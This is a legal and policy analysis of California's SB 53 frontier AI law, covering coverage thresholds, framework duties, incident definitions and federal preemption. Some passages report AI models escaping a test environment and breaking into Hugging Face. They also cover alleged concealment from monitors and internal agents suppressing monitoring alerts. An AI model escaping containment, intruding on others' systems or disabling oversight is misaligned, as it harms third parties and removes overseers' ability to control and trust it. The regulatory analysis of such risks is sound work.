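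California could replace the compute threshold with the capability thresholds that the act already requires large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks, but each company could then influence whether the law applied to it. The working group warns of widespread "null compliance" under an earlier AI policy in New York, where regulated companies decided for themselves whether they were covered.

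Independent testers would reduce that danger. California is building a system for them under two recent laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Newsom ordered agencies to fast-track both laws, according to his office. The testers may not be fully independent, however. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. Newsom's experts suggested that state officials might assign the evaluations so that companies could not choose their own auditors.

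A capability test can also go out of date. Testers may have to replace a set of hacking problems once most models can solve them, and a pass mark that only exceptional models used to reach may later cover ordinary ones. A fixed pass mark still has an advantage over a fixed compute threshold, because it covers any model that reaches it, even if more efficient training reduced the compute that model needed.

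A threshold could instead be based on user numbers, which indicate how widely a model might cause harm. The EU's Digital Services Act sets one for online platforms at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A user threshold is poorly suited to SB 53 because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal testing, so a threshold based on public users would not have covered them. Developers of open-weight models also often cannot count their users, since anyone can download and run a copy.

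A spending threshold would measure the company instead of the model. A company that spends $2 billion a year on developing AI is probably at the frontier even if it trains many efficient models and no enormous one. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposed ballot measure that would have used a version of this test, defining "frontier AI companies" partly by their scale and by whether they conducted substantial AI research and development in California. The drawback is that a cloud company would have to separate its spending on chips for research from its spending on chips it rents to customers, and it would have an incentive to attribute as much as possible to the rentals.

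The table compares these options on the five matters CDT must weigh. As of December 2026, CDT had not published the views it collected, so the third column is mostly a prediction. The EU's AI Act is foreign law and not strictly an international standard, but CDT could consider it as relevant evidence.

| Test | Similar rule elsewhere | Likely stakeholder views | Can a developer know early? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
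|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Revoked 2023 federal order | Divided | Usually | Fairly | By estimate |
| Training compute above 10^25 | EU AI Act | Startups and open-weight developers may object | Usually | Fairly | By estimate |
| Compute number on a fixed schedule | No close match | Developers may dispute the rate | Usually | Fairly | By estimate |
| Capability tests | One of several criteria in the EU AI Act | Disputes over which tests to use | No | No | Yes, with access to the model |
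| Spending on AI research | No close match | Heavily funded laboratories may object | Usually, from budgets | No | Rarely |
| Revenue alone | No close match | Large companies outside AI would object | Usually | Yes | Easily for public companies |
| Number of users | One of several criteria in the EU AI Act | Open-weight developers would object | No | Only for hosted models | Partly |
| Compute first, then capability tests | EU AI Act, broadly | Disputes over tests, but fewer models to test | In part | No | In part |

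Combining a compute threshold with capability testing could keep most of the early warning that compute provides. For example, SB 53 could automatically cover every model above 10^26 operations, and cover a model between 10^25 and 10^26 only if an independent tester found that it had a listed dangerous capability. The law would then cover a distilled model at 2 × 10^25 that could carry out a serious cyberattack, but not a translation model at 5 × 10^25.

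The developer of the distilled model wouldn't know its status until the test, so SB 53 could hardly impose duties on the developer during training. That matters less for transparency reports, which are due only when a developer deploys the model. The rule would also need a testing deadline, or a developer could avoid the duties by postponing the test.

### What the California and Carnegie reports advise

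*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers start with the purpose of the rule. If they want to protect startups, they can use headcount or revenue. If they are worried about misuse of a particular skill, they can test models for it, and if they are worried about large-scale disruption, they can measure a model's reach. They should first identify the measurement that fits the purpose, and only then consider whether a more convenient one, such as training compute, is a good enough substitute.

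The working group advises that compute thresholds "should not be used alone". It gives the reasons already described and adds that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute, and that training compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. If lawmakers use compute at all, the group suggests using it as an easy first filter to find developers that may deserve closer attention. The group received more than 60 responses to its draft. Respondents who addressed compute disagreed about how useful it was, but all accepted that it had significant flaws.

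SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It combines compute with revenue, but revenue affects which duties a frontier developer has and cannot bring a risky model trained with less than 10^26 operations under the law. It also doesn't use compute as a first filter, since crossing the threshold creates duties immediately and no state body then examines the model more closely.

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, treats coverage as an early choice that has consequences for years. It says that acting too soon can entrench bad policy and waiting can leave the public exposed, and it presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better decisions. That makes the threshold especially important, because it also determines where the evidence comes from. If dangerous models fall below 10^26 operations, their developers don't have to report incidents to the state, and CDT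 may have little evidence that the threshold is too high. CDT could compensate by looking at federal tests and academic research on models that the act doesn't cover.

The same Carnegie report calls on California to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. Training compute could then become a worse guide, because automated research might quickly find large efficiency gains. If so, a threshold based on past rates of improvement would be out of date before CDT's next annual report.

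### The best case for keeping compute

The main advantage of compute is early notice, which lets SB 53 apply before a dangerous model exists. The methods for counting operations are also fairly well established, and a data centre operator may be able to check a developer's claim. For these reasons, the California working group considers compute the most attractive cost-based measure, despite the group's criticism of it.

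Compute also still seems to predict capability at the frontier. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, considers Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, "right about on trend" for its size and training compute. This is modest evidence, since he is judging one model and gives no figures. It is also consistent with the efficiency problem, because a fixed threshold can become a poor guide to which models are dangerous even if compute still predicts which of this year's models are strongest.

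SB 53's duties are light enough that a rough threshold does limited damage. If the law required a licence to train a model, wrongly covering a harmless one could stop a useful project. Under SB 53, a small developer covered by mistake would mainly have to publish some basic facts about its model. Failing to cover a dangerous model could do much more harm than that, which is an argument for keeping a compute threshold but setting it low.

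Keeping the same measure as New York and Illinois would also spare developers a second kind of calculation. This benefit depends more on sharing a measure than on sharing an exact threshold. If California moved to 10^25 operations and the other two states stayed at 10^26, developers could still use one count for all three.

The most defensible recommendation for CDT's first report would be to keep compute as the automatic test, clarify how to count the compute used for synthetic data and distillation, and add a capability test for models somewhat below the threshold. CDT could propose the counting rules immediately. The capability test could wait until California has auditors whose results others trust, although a bill could set it up in advance.

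### The $500 million revenue line

The revenue threshold was added late, when amendments in July 2025 proposed $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. The Legislature later raised it to $500 million in response to opponents. The act doesn't adjust the figure for inflation. At 3% annual inflation, $500 million would be worth about $431 million in today's money after five years, so the threshold would gradually cover companies with less real revenue.

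The growth of AI companies is a bigger source of error. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer that earned $200 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as a large frontier developer until January 1, 2028. Throughout 2027, it would not need a frontier AI framework and would face no penalty for hiding an incident, even if it was training one of the most capable models in the world.

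A revenue threshold also misses laboratories funded by investors rather than sales. A company with no product could raise $3 billion, spend most of it on chips and train a model with more than 10^26 operations without meeting the definition of a large frontier developer. CDT aims for this definition to cover "well-resourced" frontier developers, and a company that can raise $3 billion fits that description.

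*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against general measures of company size because small companies can build influential models and large companies in other industries may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids covering those large companies by applying its revenue test only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold. But a small company with an influential model can still be exempt from the heavier duties.

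Revenue still scores well on most of CDT's five matters and is a reasonable measure of who can afford to write and maintain a frontier AI framework. Headcount would be just as simple, but an AI laboratory with few employees can still spend heavily on computing.

CDT could keep those advantages and recommend an alternative test for companies with little revenue. For example, a frontier developer could count as large if, in the preceding year, it either earned $500 million in revenue or spent $500 million on AI training and research. Most large developers could determine their status from revenue alone. Only the investor-funded laboratories would need to work out how much of their spending counted. They would already have spending figures for their investors, but the state would have no easy way to check those figures.

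## Which parts of the assessment duties stay current

A new compute or revenue threshold would change which developers SB 53 covers, but not what they must assess or report. Those duties change through other processes, only some of which have a timetable.

| Route of change | What it can change | Timetable | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer revises its frontier AI framework | Capability thresholds, tests, mitigations and use of outside assessors, and so the content of risk summaries | Review at least once a year | Large frontier developer |
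| CDT recommends a change and the Legislature passes a bill | Which developers and models the act covers | CDT reports every year | Legislature |
| OES designates a federal text and the developer opts in | Deadline, format and recipient of the developer's incident reports | None | OES, then each developer |
| The Legislature passes a bill on its own initiative | Definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, California's reporting deadlines, the subjects a framework must address | None | Legislature |

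Only a bill could end the duty to send OES summaries of internal use, but a large frontier developer can replace the three-month interval between them with "another reasonable schedule" by writing to the office.

### Why developers decide most of what they assess

SB 53 lets each large frontier developer decide, in its own framework, which tests its models must take and which results count as dangerous (section 22757.12(a), as reproduced by AGORA). The other assessment duties depend on that framework. A transparency report must summarise the assessments the developer carried out under it, and the confidential summaries for OES cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a framework does not call for a particular test, the developer will often have no result to summarise.

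Suppose a developer's framework, written in January, tests each model working alone. By autumn, the company is running hundreds of copies together, and the group can do things that no single copy can. If the company keeps the old tests, it can still find each model below its danger threshold and publish an accurate summary of the results. It would probably have met its assessment duties, as long as it reviews the framework each year and does not mislead anyone about the risk. Groups of agents are a real concern. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI warned that capable agents can now "collaborate through unapproved channels", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

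The developer can use the yearly review to fix such a gap but does not have to, because it must update the framework only "as appropriate". The framework must also describe what triggers an update. A cautious developer could promise a new review after every serious incident or before every major release, and it would then have to keep that promise.

A developer can also use a review to weaken its framework. For example, it can drop a promise of outside testing before every release, provided it publishes the new version within 30 days, along with a justification that critics could examine. The Attorney General could seek a penalty for a release that broke the promise while it was in force, but SB 53 does not prohibit dropping the promise.

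### How outside standards enter a framework

A framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the developer does not have to adopt any particular standard. If its framework promises to follow one, the developer must do so or risk a penalty.

Federal guidance can therefore affect risk assessments in California without any action by OES. A CAISI manual on testing whether models can help with a biological attack would not qualify for designation, but a large developer could adopt it in its framework. The Attorney General could then sue the developer if it skipped the tests.

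Whether the tests then stay current depends on the framework's wording. If the developer promises to follow the 2026 edition, it doesn't have to adopt a better 2027 edition until it revises the framework. A promise to follow the latest edition would bring in new tests automatically, but it would also commit the developer to tests it had never seen. Most company lawyers would probably choose to name a specific year's edition.

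The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what a framework must address. Suppose a model helps criminals carry out 100 separate attacks, each causing $20 million in damage. The total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near $1 billion. Unless the model also poses a risk of a larger attack, the developer can leave the problem out of its framework, even after its annual review. It could include the problem voluntarily, but only new legislation could require it to.

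### The case for leaving the content to developers

Developers know their models best and can change a test within weeks, while a bill can take most of a year. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims.

SB 53 gives no state body the power to approve a framework or run its own tests on a model, so state officials have to rely on company documents, incident reports and employees who come forward. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) contends that companies' internal risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. He offers little evidence for this broad claim, but developers have a clear incentive to understate risks, because finding a serious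 danger may mean delaying a profitable release.

Companies' risk assessments are also difficult to compare. In finding (l) of the bill, the Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53 standardises the subjects that a framework addresses, not the methods. Two companies can both report a low risk of biological misuse after giving their models different tests with different pass marks, so a reader may be unable to tell which model is safer.

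### Was the Hugging Face break-in a critical safety incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without human direction. If the models exceeded the compute threshold, OpenAI's duty to report depended on whether the episode matched one of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident.

Unauthorised access to model weights is the easiest to rule out because it counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and nobody reported either. Even if the models had copied another company's frontier model from Hugging Face's servers, the copying alone would not have been reportable.

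Harm from a catastrophic risk fits the conduct better, because the models carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, and both are on the statute's list. But the reported harm was far too small to qualify. The definition's high thresholds for casualties and damage make it hard to argue that a catastrophic risk "materialises" whenever the dangerous conduct occurs, even if the damage is minor. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the break-in one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, but their harms can't be added together because the statute requires the harm to arise from a single incident.

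The episode was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, although SB 53 does not define the term. OpenAI would have had to report it if the law did not also require that the loss of control cause death or bodily injury.

The only remaining possible ground for a report is deception of the developer, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits when describing what companies must report. No injury is required, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A model can escape from a test environment without deceiving its developer. The argument for a report would be much stronger if the models also hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

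The exception for evaluations probably would not cover OpenAI's test of the models. It applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and this one was designed to test hacking skill.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The allegation concerns OpenAI's models in general, and no court has ruled on it. He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That may be a better candidate for a reportable incident than the break-in, because the agents were in ordinary internal use and suppressing an alert can be a way of deceiving whoever relies on it. The state would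 still have to show that the agents had actually done this and that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

On the public evidence, the break-in was probably not reportable, which agrees with Politico's account. The question is not settled, though, because of the uncertainty about deception.

### Why neither clause could have widened the definition

CDT's annual review could not have made the break-in reportable, because it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. If the Legislature had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations before July, the same narrow definition would have applied to more models. CDT could still say that the incident definition is too narrow, but SB 53 does not require it to give that advice.

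A designation by OES would not have changed California's definition either, though it could have produced a similar result for some developers. Suppose OES had designated a federal rule that required a report of every loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. If OpenAI had opted in and then failed to report the break-in, it would have violated SB 53 by failing to meet the federal standard. A competitor that had not opted in could have left an identical incident unreported. A federal agency would also have had to write the wider definition first, and none had.

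Changes to OpenAI's framework could come sooner than changes under either clause. The Los Angeles Times reports that, after the break-in, OpenAI said it was strengthening controls on its agents and isolating its test environments more thoroughly. If such changes amount to a material modification of its framework, OpenAI must publish them with a justification. OES might also learn something from the confidential summaries, if OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from its tests and if testing a model counts as "internal use", which SB 53 does not define.

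The state has meanwhile relied on older law. On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). CBS News reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and neither it nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

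SB 53 does not block a suit of this kind, because section 5(c) makes the bill's duties cumulative with those under other laws and preserves existing remedies. Even after a designation, a developer that fully followed the designated federal rule would be deemed compliant with California's incident reporting section but could still face a nuisance claim over the incident itself.

### The executive order and the November report

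In Executive Order N-9-26 of September 18, 2026, Newsom directed the Government Operations Agency and OES to recommend changes to state law by November 16, according to CalMatters. Moses adds that Newsom asked in the order about embedded auditors, who would work inside the companies they check.

The Government Operations Agency released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The agency consulted OES and four outside experts, according to the governor's summary. The report's proposals would change both what developers must assess and what they must report.

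The largest change is that the state would set baseline standards. Independent assessors would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would then no longer have the final say over what their assessments cover. A framework that omitted an important test would fall short of the state's minimum, even if the developer followed that framework exactly.

State standards can go out of date too, so it matters who would update them. If the Legislature wrote the tests into a statute, they could fall behind the technology and need a new bill to change, like the 10^26 threshold. In *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of favourable reactions, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, describes the proposal as state authority to create mandatory minimum safety standards. That suggests an agency would write them. Legislators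 would then have to accept a kind of delegation that they removed from SB 53 in 2025, when they took away the Attorney General's power over the definitions.

The report also addresses a definition that CDT must review, that of a large frontier developer. It recommends that heavy spending on AI research and development should qualify a company regardless of its revenue, according to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, in the same collection. This would extend the framework duties to laboratories that rely on investors' money. CDT could endorse the idea in its first report, or propose a spending threshold and a way to measure spending.

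CalMatters reports that the state standards would refer to national and international ones. This could mean anything from citing those standards to adopting them in full. If California adopted a federal test by reference, developers would run one test instead of two, but the state would have to decide whether to follow later federal changes automatically. CalMatters lists no recommendation to widen the designation clause. Unless a bill widened it, a developer that met an equally strict federal safety standard would still have to show separately that it met California's.

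### What a bill would have to settle

None of these proposals can change a developer's duties until the Legislature acts. Searches in December 2026 found no bill to enact them, and legislators cannot introduce bills before December 7. In September, Newsom raised the possibility of a special session, and AVERI has urged him to call one or use his existing powers. He can order agencies to work faster, but the definition of a critical safety incident is set by statute.

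A wider definition will be hard to draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the incident proposals but cautioned that much depends on the legislation's wording. If the Legislature simply removed "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control definition, developers might have to report every agent that ignored an instruction and deleted the wrong file. OES could receive thousands of trivial reports and miss the serious ones.

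SB 53's whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, has a separate definition of "critical safety incident" that could serve as a template. It includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in property damage or loss, even if nobody is hurt, and it covers all foundation models, not only those above 10^26 operations. The Legislature could likewise add property damage to the loss-of-control definition. That would cover a break-in in which models destroyed valuable data, but perhaps not one in which they damaged nothing. A definition based on unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would cover both.

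The bill would need to amend both definitions, because the whistleblower protections apply to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and the Labor Code has its own definition of those incidents. If legislators widened only the reporting definition, an employee who worked solely on harmless escapes from test environments might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. The November report also recommends protecting contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters.

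Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to hire an auditor. According to Moses, the state's criteria for recognising independent verification organisations under SB 813 are due on May 1, 2027, and the registry of AI auditors under AB 1405 starts in 2029. If a new bill required audits from January 2028, developers would need auditors a year before the registry opened. Bullock notes that the November report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors.

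Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. His statement did not commit Anthropic to supporting any particular bill. OpenAI's earlier requests for stronger rules also suggest that the large laboratories may accept some changes. But broad support for "better reporting" could shrink once a bill specifies what companies must report and how soon.

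### How a 48-hour deadline would affect a federal designation

The report proposes shortening the ordinary reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. That change would also make a federal substitute harder to accept, because OES must compare the federal rule with California's current one.

If a federal rule covers the same incidents as SB 53 and has the same 24-hour duty for urgent danger, whether its ordinary deadline passes the test depends on how it compares with California's ordinary deadline.

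| Federal deadline | Compared with 15 days | Compared with 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Stricter | Stricter |
| 72 hours | Stricter | One day longer, so open to argument |
| 10 days | Stricter | Five times as long, so probably fails |
| 15 days | Same | More than seven times as long, so almost certainly fails |

The 72-hour row matters most in practice because CISA's proposed cyber rule uses that deadline and a future federal AI rule might copy it. OES could reasonably decide that one extra day makes no substantial difference, since a developer must disclose urgent dangers within 24 hours anyway. It could also decide that a deadline 50% longer than California's is not equivalent. The Legislature could settle the question by stating in the bill whether 72 hours is close enough.

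OES could be misled if it compares only the lengths of the deadlines, because they may start at different moments. SB 53 counts from when a developer "discovers" an incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* notes that the act does not define the word. Suppose an alert gives a developer reason to suspect an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, and its engineers confirm it at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. If discovery means confirmation, a 48-hour California deadline would expire on Friday morning, a day after a federal 72-hour deadline that started with a reasonable belief on Monday. If discovery means the first alert, the California deadline would expire just as the engineers confirmed the incident. This two-day uncertainty hardly matters when developers have 15 days to report.

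Suppose OES designated the ten-day federal rule while California's deadline was still 15 days. A new 48-hour deadline takes effect on January 1, 2028. The federal rule has not changed, but it is no longer substantially equivalent, so OES must revoke the designation. Developers that have opted in remain deemed compliant until OES revokes it.

If OES revokes the designation on March 1, a developer that had opted in to the federal rule could report a February 1 incident to the federal agency as late as February 11, while a developer that had not opted in would have to report an identical incident to OES by February 3. For two months, the shorter deadline would not apply to companies that had chosen the federal rule.

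A developer that discovered an incident on February 25 might plan to report it by the federal deadline of March 6. If the developer lost its deemed compliance on March 1, California's 48-hour deadline would already have passed. SB 53 has no transitional rule for this. OES could apply the revocation only to incidents discovered after it took effect, or the Legislature could give OES time to review existing designations before the new deadline began.

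A wider incident definition in California could disqualify a federal rule even if the rule's deadline were short enough. For example, if California began requiring reports of loss of control without injury, a federal rule limited to deaths and injuries would not cover those incidents.

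## When SB 53 yields to federal law, and what the executive branch has tried

OES decides whether a federal rule may substitute for California's incident reporting, but it has no role when federal law preempts that reporting. Section 5 of the bill covers preemption. It is not in any of California's codes, so someone who reads only the Business and Professions Code will miss it, but it has the same legal force as the rest of the act.

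### What Section 5 gives up

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces section 5(e), which provides that the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This adds almost nothing to the Supremacy Clause of the United States Constitution, which already puts valid federal law above state law. If Congress displaced California's 15-day deadline, courts would refuse to enforce the deadline even without section 5(e). Section 5(e) also does not make preemption easier to prove, because a court must still look to federal law to see what it displaces.

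The words "to the extent" help California somewhat, because they direct a court to set aside only the part of the act that federal law reaches. Section 5(a) does something similar for other legal defects by making the act's provisions severable, so a court that strikes one down should keep whatever can work without it.

If a federal rule displaced all of section 22757.13, large frontier developers would still have to publish frontier AI frameworks, and CDT would still review the definitions every year. The designation clause would have no practical use, since developers would no longer have to send California a report that a federal one could replace.

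Other parts of the act are harder to separate. If a court struck down the duty to have a framework and a large developer then dropped its own, the developer might have no assessments to summarise in its transparency reports.

Section 5(d) is a more generous concession. If a duty under the act "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a frontier developer's contract with a federal body, the duty does not apply. A contract is not ordinarily a federal law and would not displace a state statute by itself, so the Constitution probably does not require this concession.

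For example, the Department of War might buy a model under a contract that forbids the developer to tell anyone outside the department about the model's failures. If the model then deceives the developer during internal use to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, SB 53 requires the developer to report the incident to OES within 15 days. Because the developer cannot comply with both the contract and this requirement, it owes California no report of that incident, but it must still report incidents involving its other models.

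A contract that required a report to the department within 48 hours would not override any of SB 53's requirements, because the developer could report to both the department and California. A contract that protected only technical details probably would not either, because California's report is short and a developer could often write it without revealing how the model works. The act does not define "strictly", but a duty that merely makes a contract more awkward to perform does not seem to strictly conflict with it.

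Conflicts over published documents should be less common than conflicts over incident reports, because section 22757.12(f) lets developers redact the documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. The act has no similar provision for incident reports.

The contract clause requires much less of a developer than the designation clause does. OES does not have to approve the contract, the contract need not replace the duty it removes, and the exemption can cover any part of the act, including the framework. The contract may also be secret, in which case the Attorney General might first learn of it when a developer raises it as a defence. A developer could ask a federal agency to add a confidentiality term. A court might be suspicious of a term whose only purpose is to avoid state law, but section 5(d) makes no exception for one.

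CAISI's testing agreements could therefore matter here even though they probably do not qualify for designation. To matter, an agreement would have to be a contract that forbids something SB 53 requires.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Congress can displace state law by saying so in a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) cites the federal cigarette labelling law in a comment to a federal agency that California's Attorney General also signed. That law bars states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on advertising for cigarettes whose packets carry the federal labels.

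The effect of a federal preemption clause on SB 53 would depend on its wording. If Congress barred states from requiring AI developers to report safety incidents, section 22757.13 would be preempted, but the framework duties would probably survive. The comment cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), under which a clause defining the scope of a statute's preemption implies that state law outside that scope survives. No federal statute has such a clause for frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast observed on November 29, 2026, that the main attempts of the past year were an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute".

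Field preemption can apply without an express preemption clause. It applies where federal regulation is so complete, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot adopt even rules that match the federal ones. Nuclear safety is the standard example. Frontier AI is far from meeting this test because Congress has not enacted comprehensive regulation of it.

CISA's long rule on cyber incidents, once final, would be weak evidence that the federal government had taken over AI incident reporting. In *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), which the Massachusetts comment quotes, the Supreme Court reasoned that agencies normally go into more detail than Congress does, so a rule's detail alone does little to show that states must keep out. A challenger might do better to argue that defence against biological weapons and cyberattacks is a federal concern, but states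 also prosecute such attacks and respond to the emergencies they cause.

Conflict preemption comes in two forms. One is impossibility, where nobody can obey both laws. Suppose a federal statute required developers to report incidents to a federal agency and forbade them to tell anyone else for 30 days. A developer could not then report to OES within 15 days, as SB 53 requires. If the statute only required a federal report within 72 hours, the developer could obey both laws by sending two reports.

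The other form, obstacle preemption, is looser and harder to predict. It covers state laws that people can obey without breaking federal law but that interfere with what Congress was trying to do. If Congress had promised confidentiality so that companies would report candidly, a developer could argue that a second report to a state office undermined that promise. California could reply that SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's Public Records Act. That would only partly answer the argument, because SB 53 also lets OES pass the reports to the Legislature and other state agencies.

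### How much protection the designation clause gives

The designation clause weakens an argument that SB 53 conflicts with federal law. In the example of the 30-day secrecy rule, OES could designate the federal statute if its standards were equivalent to California's. A developer that opted in could then comply with both laws by reporting to the federal agency alone.

Until OES acts, though, the developer faces two incompatible duties, and it has no right to make OES act. A court would probably decide the case on the rules in force. The clause lets California fix a conflict after it appears but does not prevent one.

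Designation also helps California least when the federal rule is weak. OES could not designate a federal rule that covered only half of the incidents SB 53 covers. A developer could usually obey both laws by following the stricter one, so an impossibility claim would fail. But if Congress had deliberately kept the rule narrow to spare developers a heavier burden, the obstacle argument would be strongest, and California could not answer it with a designation.

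The clause cannot prevent express preemption. If Congress barred states from requiring incident reports, California's reporting section would still impose a state requirement on a developer that had opted into a federal standard, because the Attorney General could sue a large developer that failed to report under that standard. Some federal statutes, however, displace only state requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. If Congress used that wording, California could argue that an opted-in developer's duty does neither.

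SB 53 could also be challenged over its effect on interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts treat this as a limit on state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden that trade excessively. SB 53 treats developers alike wherever they are based, but its definition of a frontier developer does not require any connection with California, whereas the RAISE Act requires one with New York. Read literally, SB 53 covers a company that trains and uses a model entirely in Texas.

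A court could avoid the problem by interpreting the act to cover only developers with a connection to California. The state could also rely on a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld its ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, despite the ban's effects on farmers in other states. But the pork ban regulated sales inside California, so a developer with no business there would have a better case than the farmers did. Even if California accepted a federal report from the developer, that would not resolve a complaint that the state had no power over it.

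It would not answer a free speech challenge either. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and SB 53 consists largely of disclosure requirements. Its incident reports are fairly easy to defend because they are factual and confidential. The frontier AI framework is harder to defend because a developer must publish its judgements about which dangers matter and how to manage them.

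In 2024 the federal appeals court for California ruled that the First Amendment was probably violated by parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. California could distinguish SB 53 by arguing that tests of whether a model assists with weapons are technical safety information, not opinions on a political controversy. The designation clause would not help California, because it does not cover frameworks and because a report to a federal agency is still compelled speech if the state can punish a company for not sending it.

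### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs federal officials to act against state AI laws until one exists. An executive order can instruct executive branch officials, but it cannot by itself repeal or displace a state statute, so each of the order's measures depends on a power those officials already have.

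| Measure | Legal basis | Timing | Possible effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Justice Department's power to bring suits | Announced January 9, 2026; merged into a larger body in October | A court could block all or part of it |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 47 U.S.C. 902(b) | Due March 11, 2026 | Referral for a lawsuit; loss of funds |
| Conditions on broadband money | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f) | Notice due March 11, 2026 | California could lose money for keeping it |
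| Federal Communications Commission disclosure standard | None cited | Proceeding due within 90 days after the list appears | Displacement of conflicting duties, if the commission has authority |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Due March 11, 2026; proposed July 1 | Little |
| Recommendation to Congress | President's power to recommend laws | Framework published March 20, 2026 | None unless Congress acts |

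The task force's "sole responsibility" under the order was to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but it also allows challenges on any other ground on which the Attorney General considers a law illegal. The preemption argument looks weak against SB 53 because there is no federal regulation of frontier models that the law could conflict with.

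An October 13 memorandum folded the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body deals mainly with criminals, fraudsters and foreign states that misuse AI. But the memorandum also puts it in charge of coordinating the department's "affirmative civil litigation" on the subject, as quoted in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That term means suits the government brings, so a challenge to SB 53 remains possible.

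The Commerce Department's list must identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. SB 53 does not regulate what a model answers, but it could fall into the disclosure category. The order names only Colorado's law. Broadband Breakfast's November review of the year's federal measures does not mention a published list, so it is unclear whether SB 53 is on one.

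If SB 53 were listed, developers would still have to comply with it, but California could lose money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, which helps states extend internet access. The order seeks to deny states with listed laws the program's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. California could keep SB 53 and forgo those funds.

Other federal grants could affect the act more directly. The order directs agencies to consider requiring a state to promise not to enforce its AI law for as long as a grant lasts. Only California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, so if the state made that promise, a large developer could stop reporting incidents without risking a fine. The duties would remain law, and employees could still sue over retaliation. California could refuse the grant or challenge the condition in court,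 since agencies may attach only conditions that Congress has allowed.

### A federal disclosure standard could help or displace SB 53

The order's plan for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bears most directly on SB 53, because both concern AI reporting and disclosure. Once the Commerce Department publishes its list, the FCC's chairman has 90 days to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that preempts conflicting state laws.

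The FCC's authority is doubtful because the agency regulates communications, and the order does not cite a statute that extends its power to AI developers. The Massachusetts comment quotes *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), which the FCC lost. The Supreme Court held in that case that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has delegated to it.

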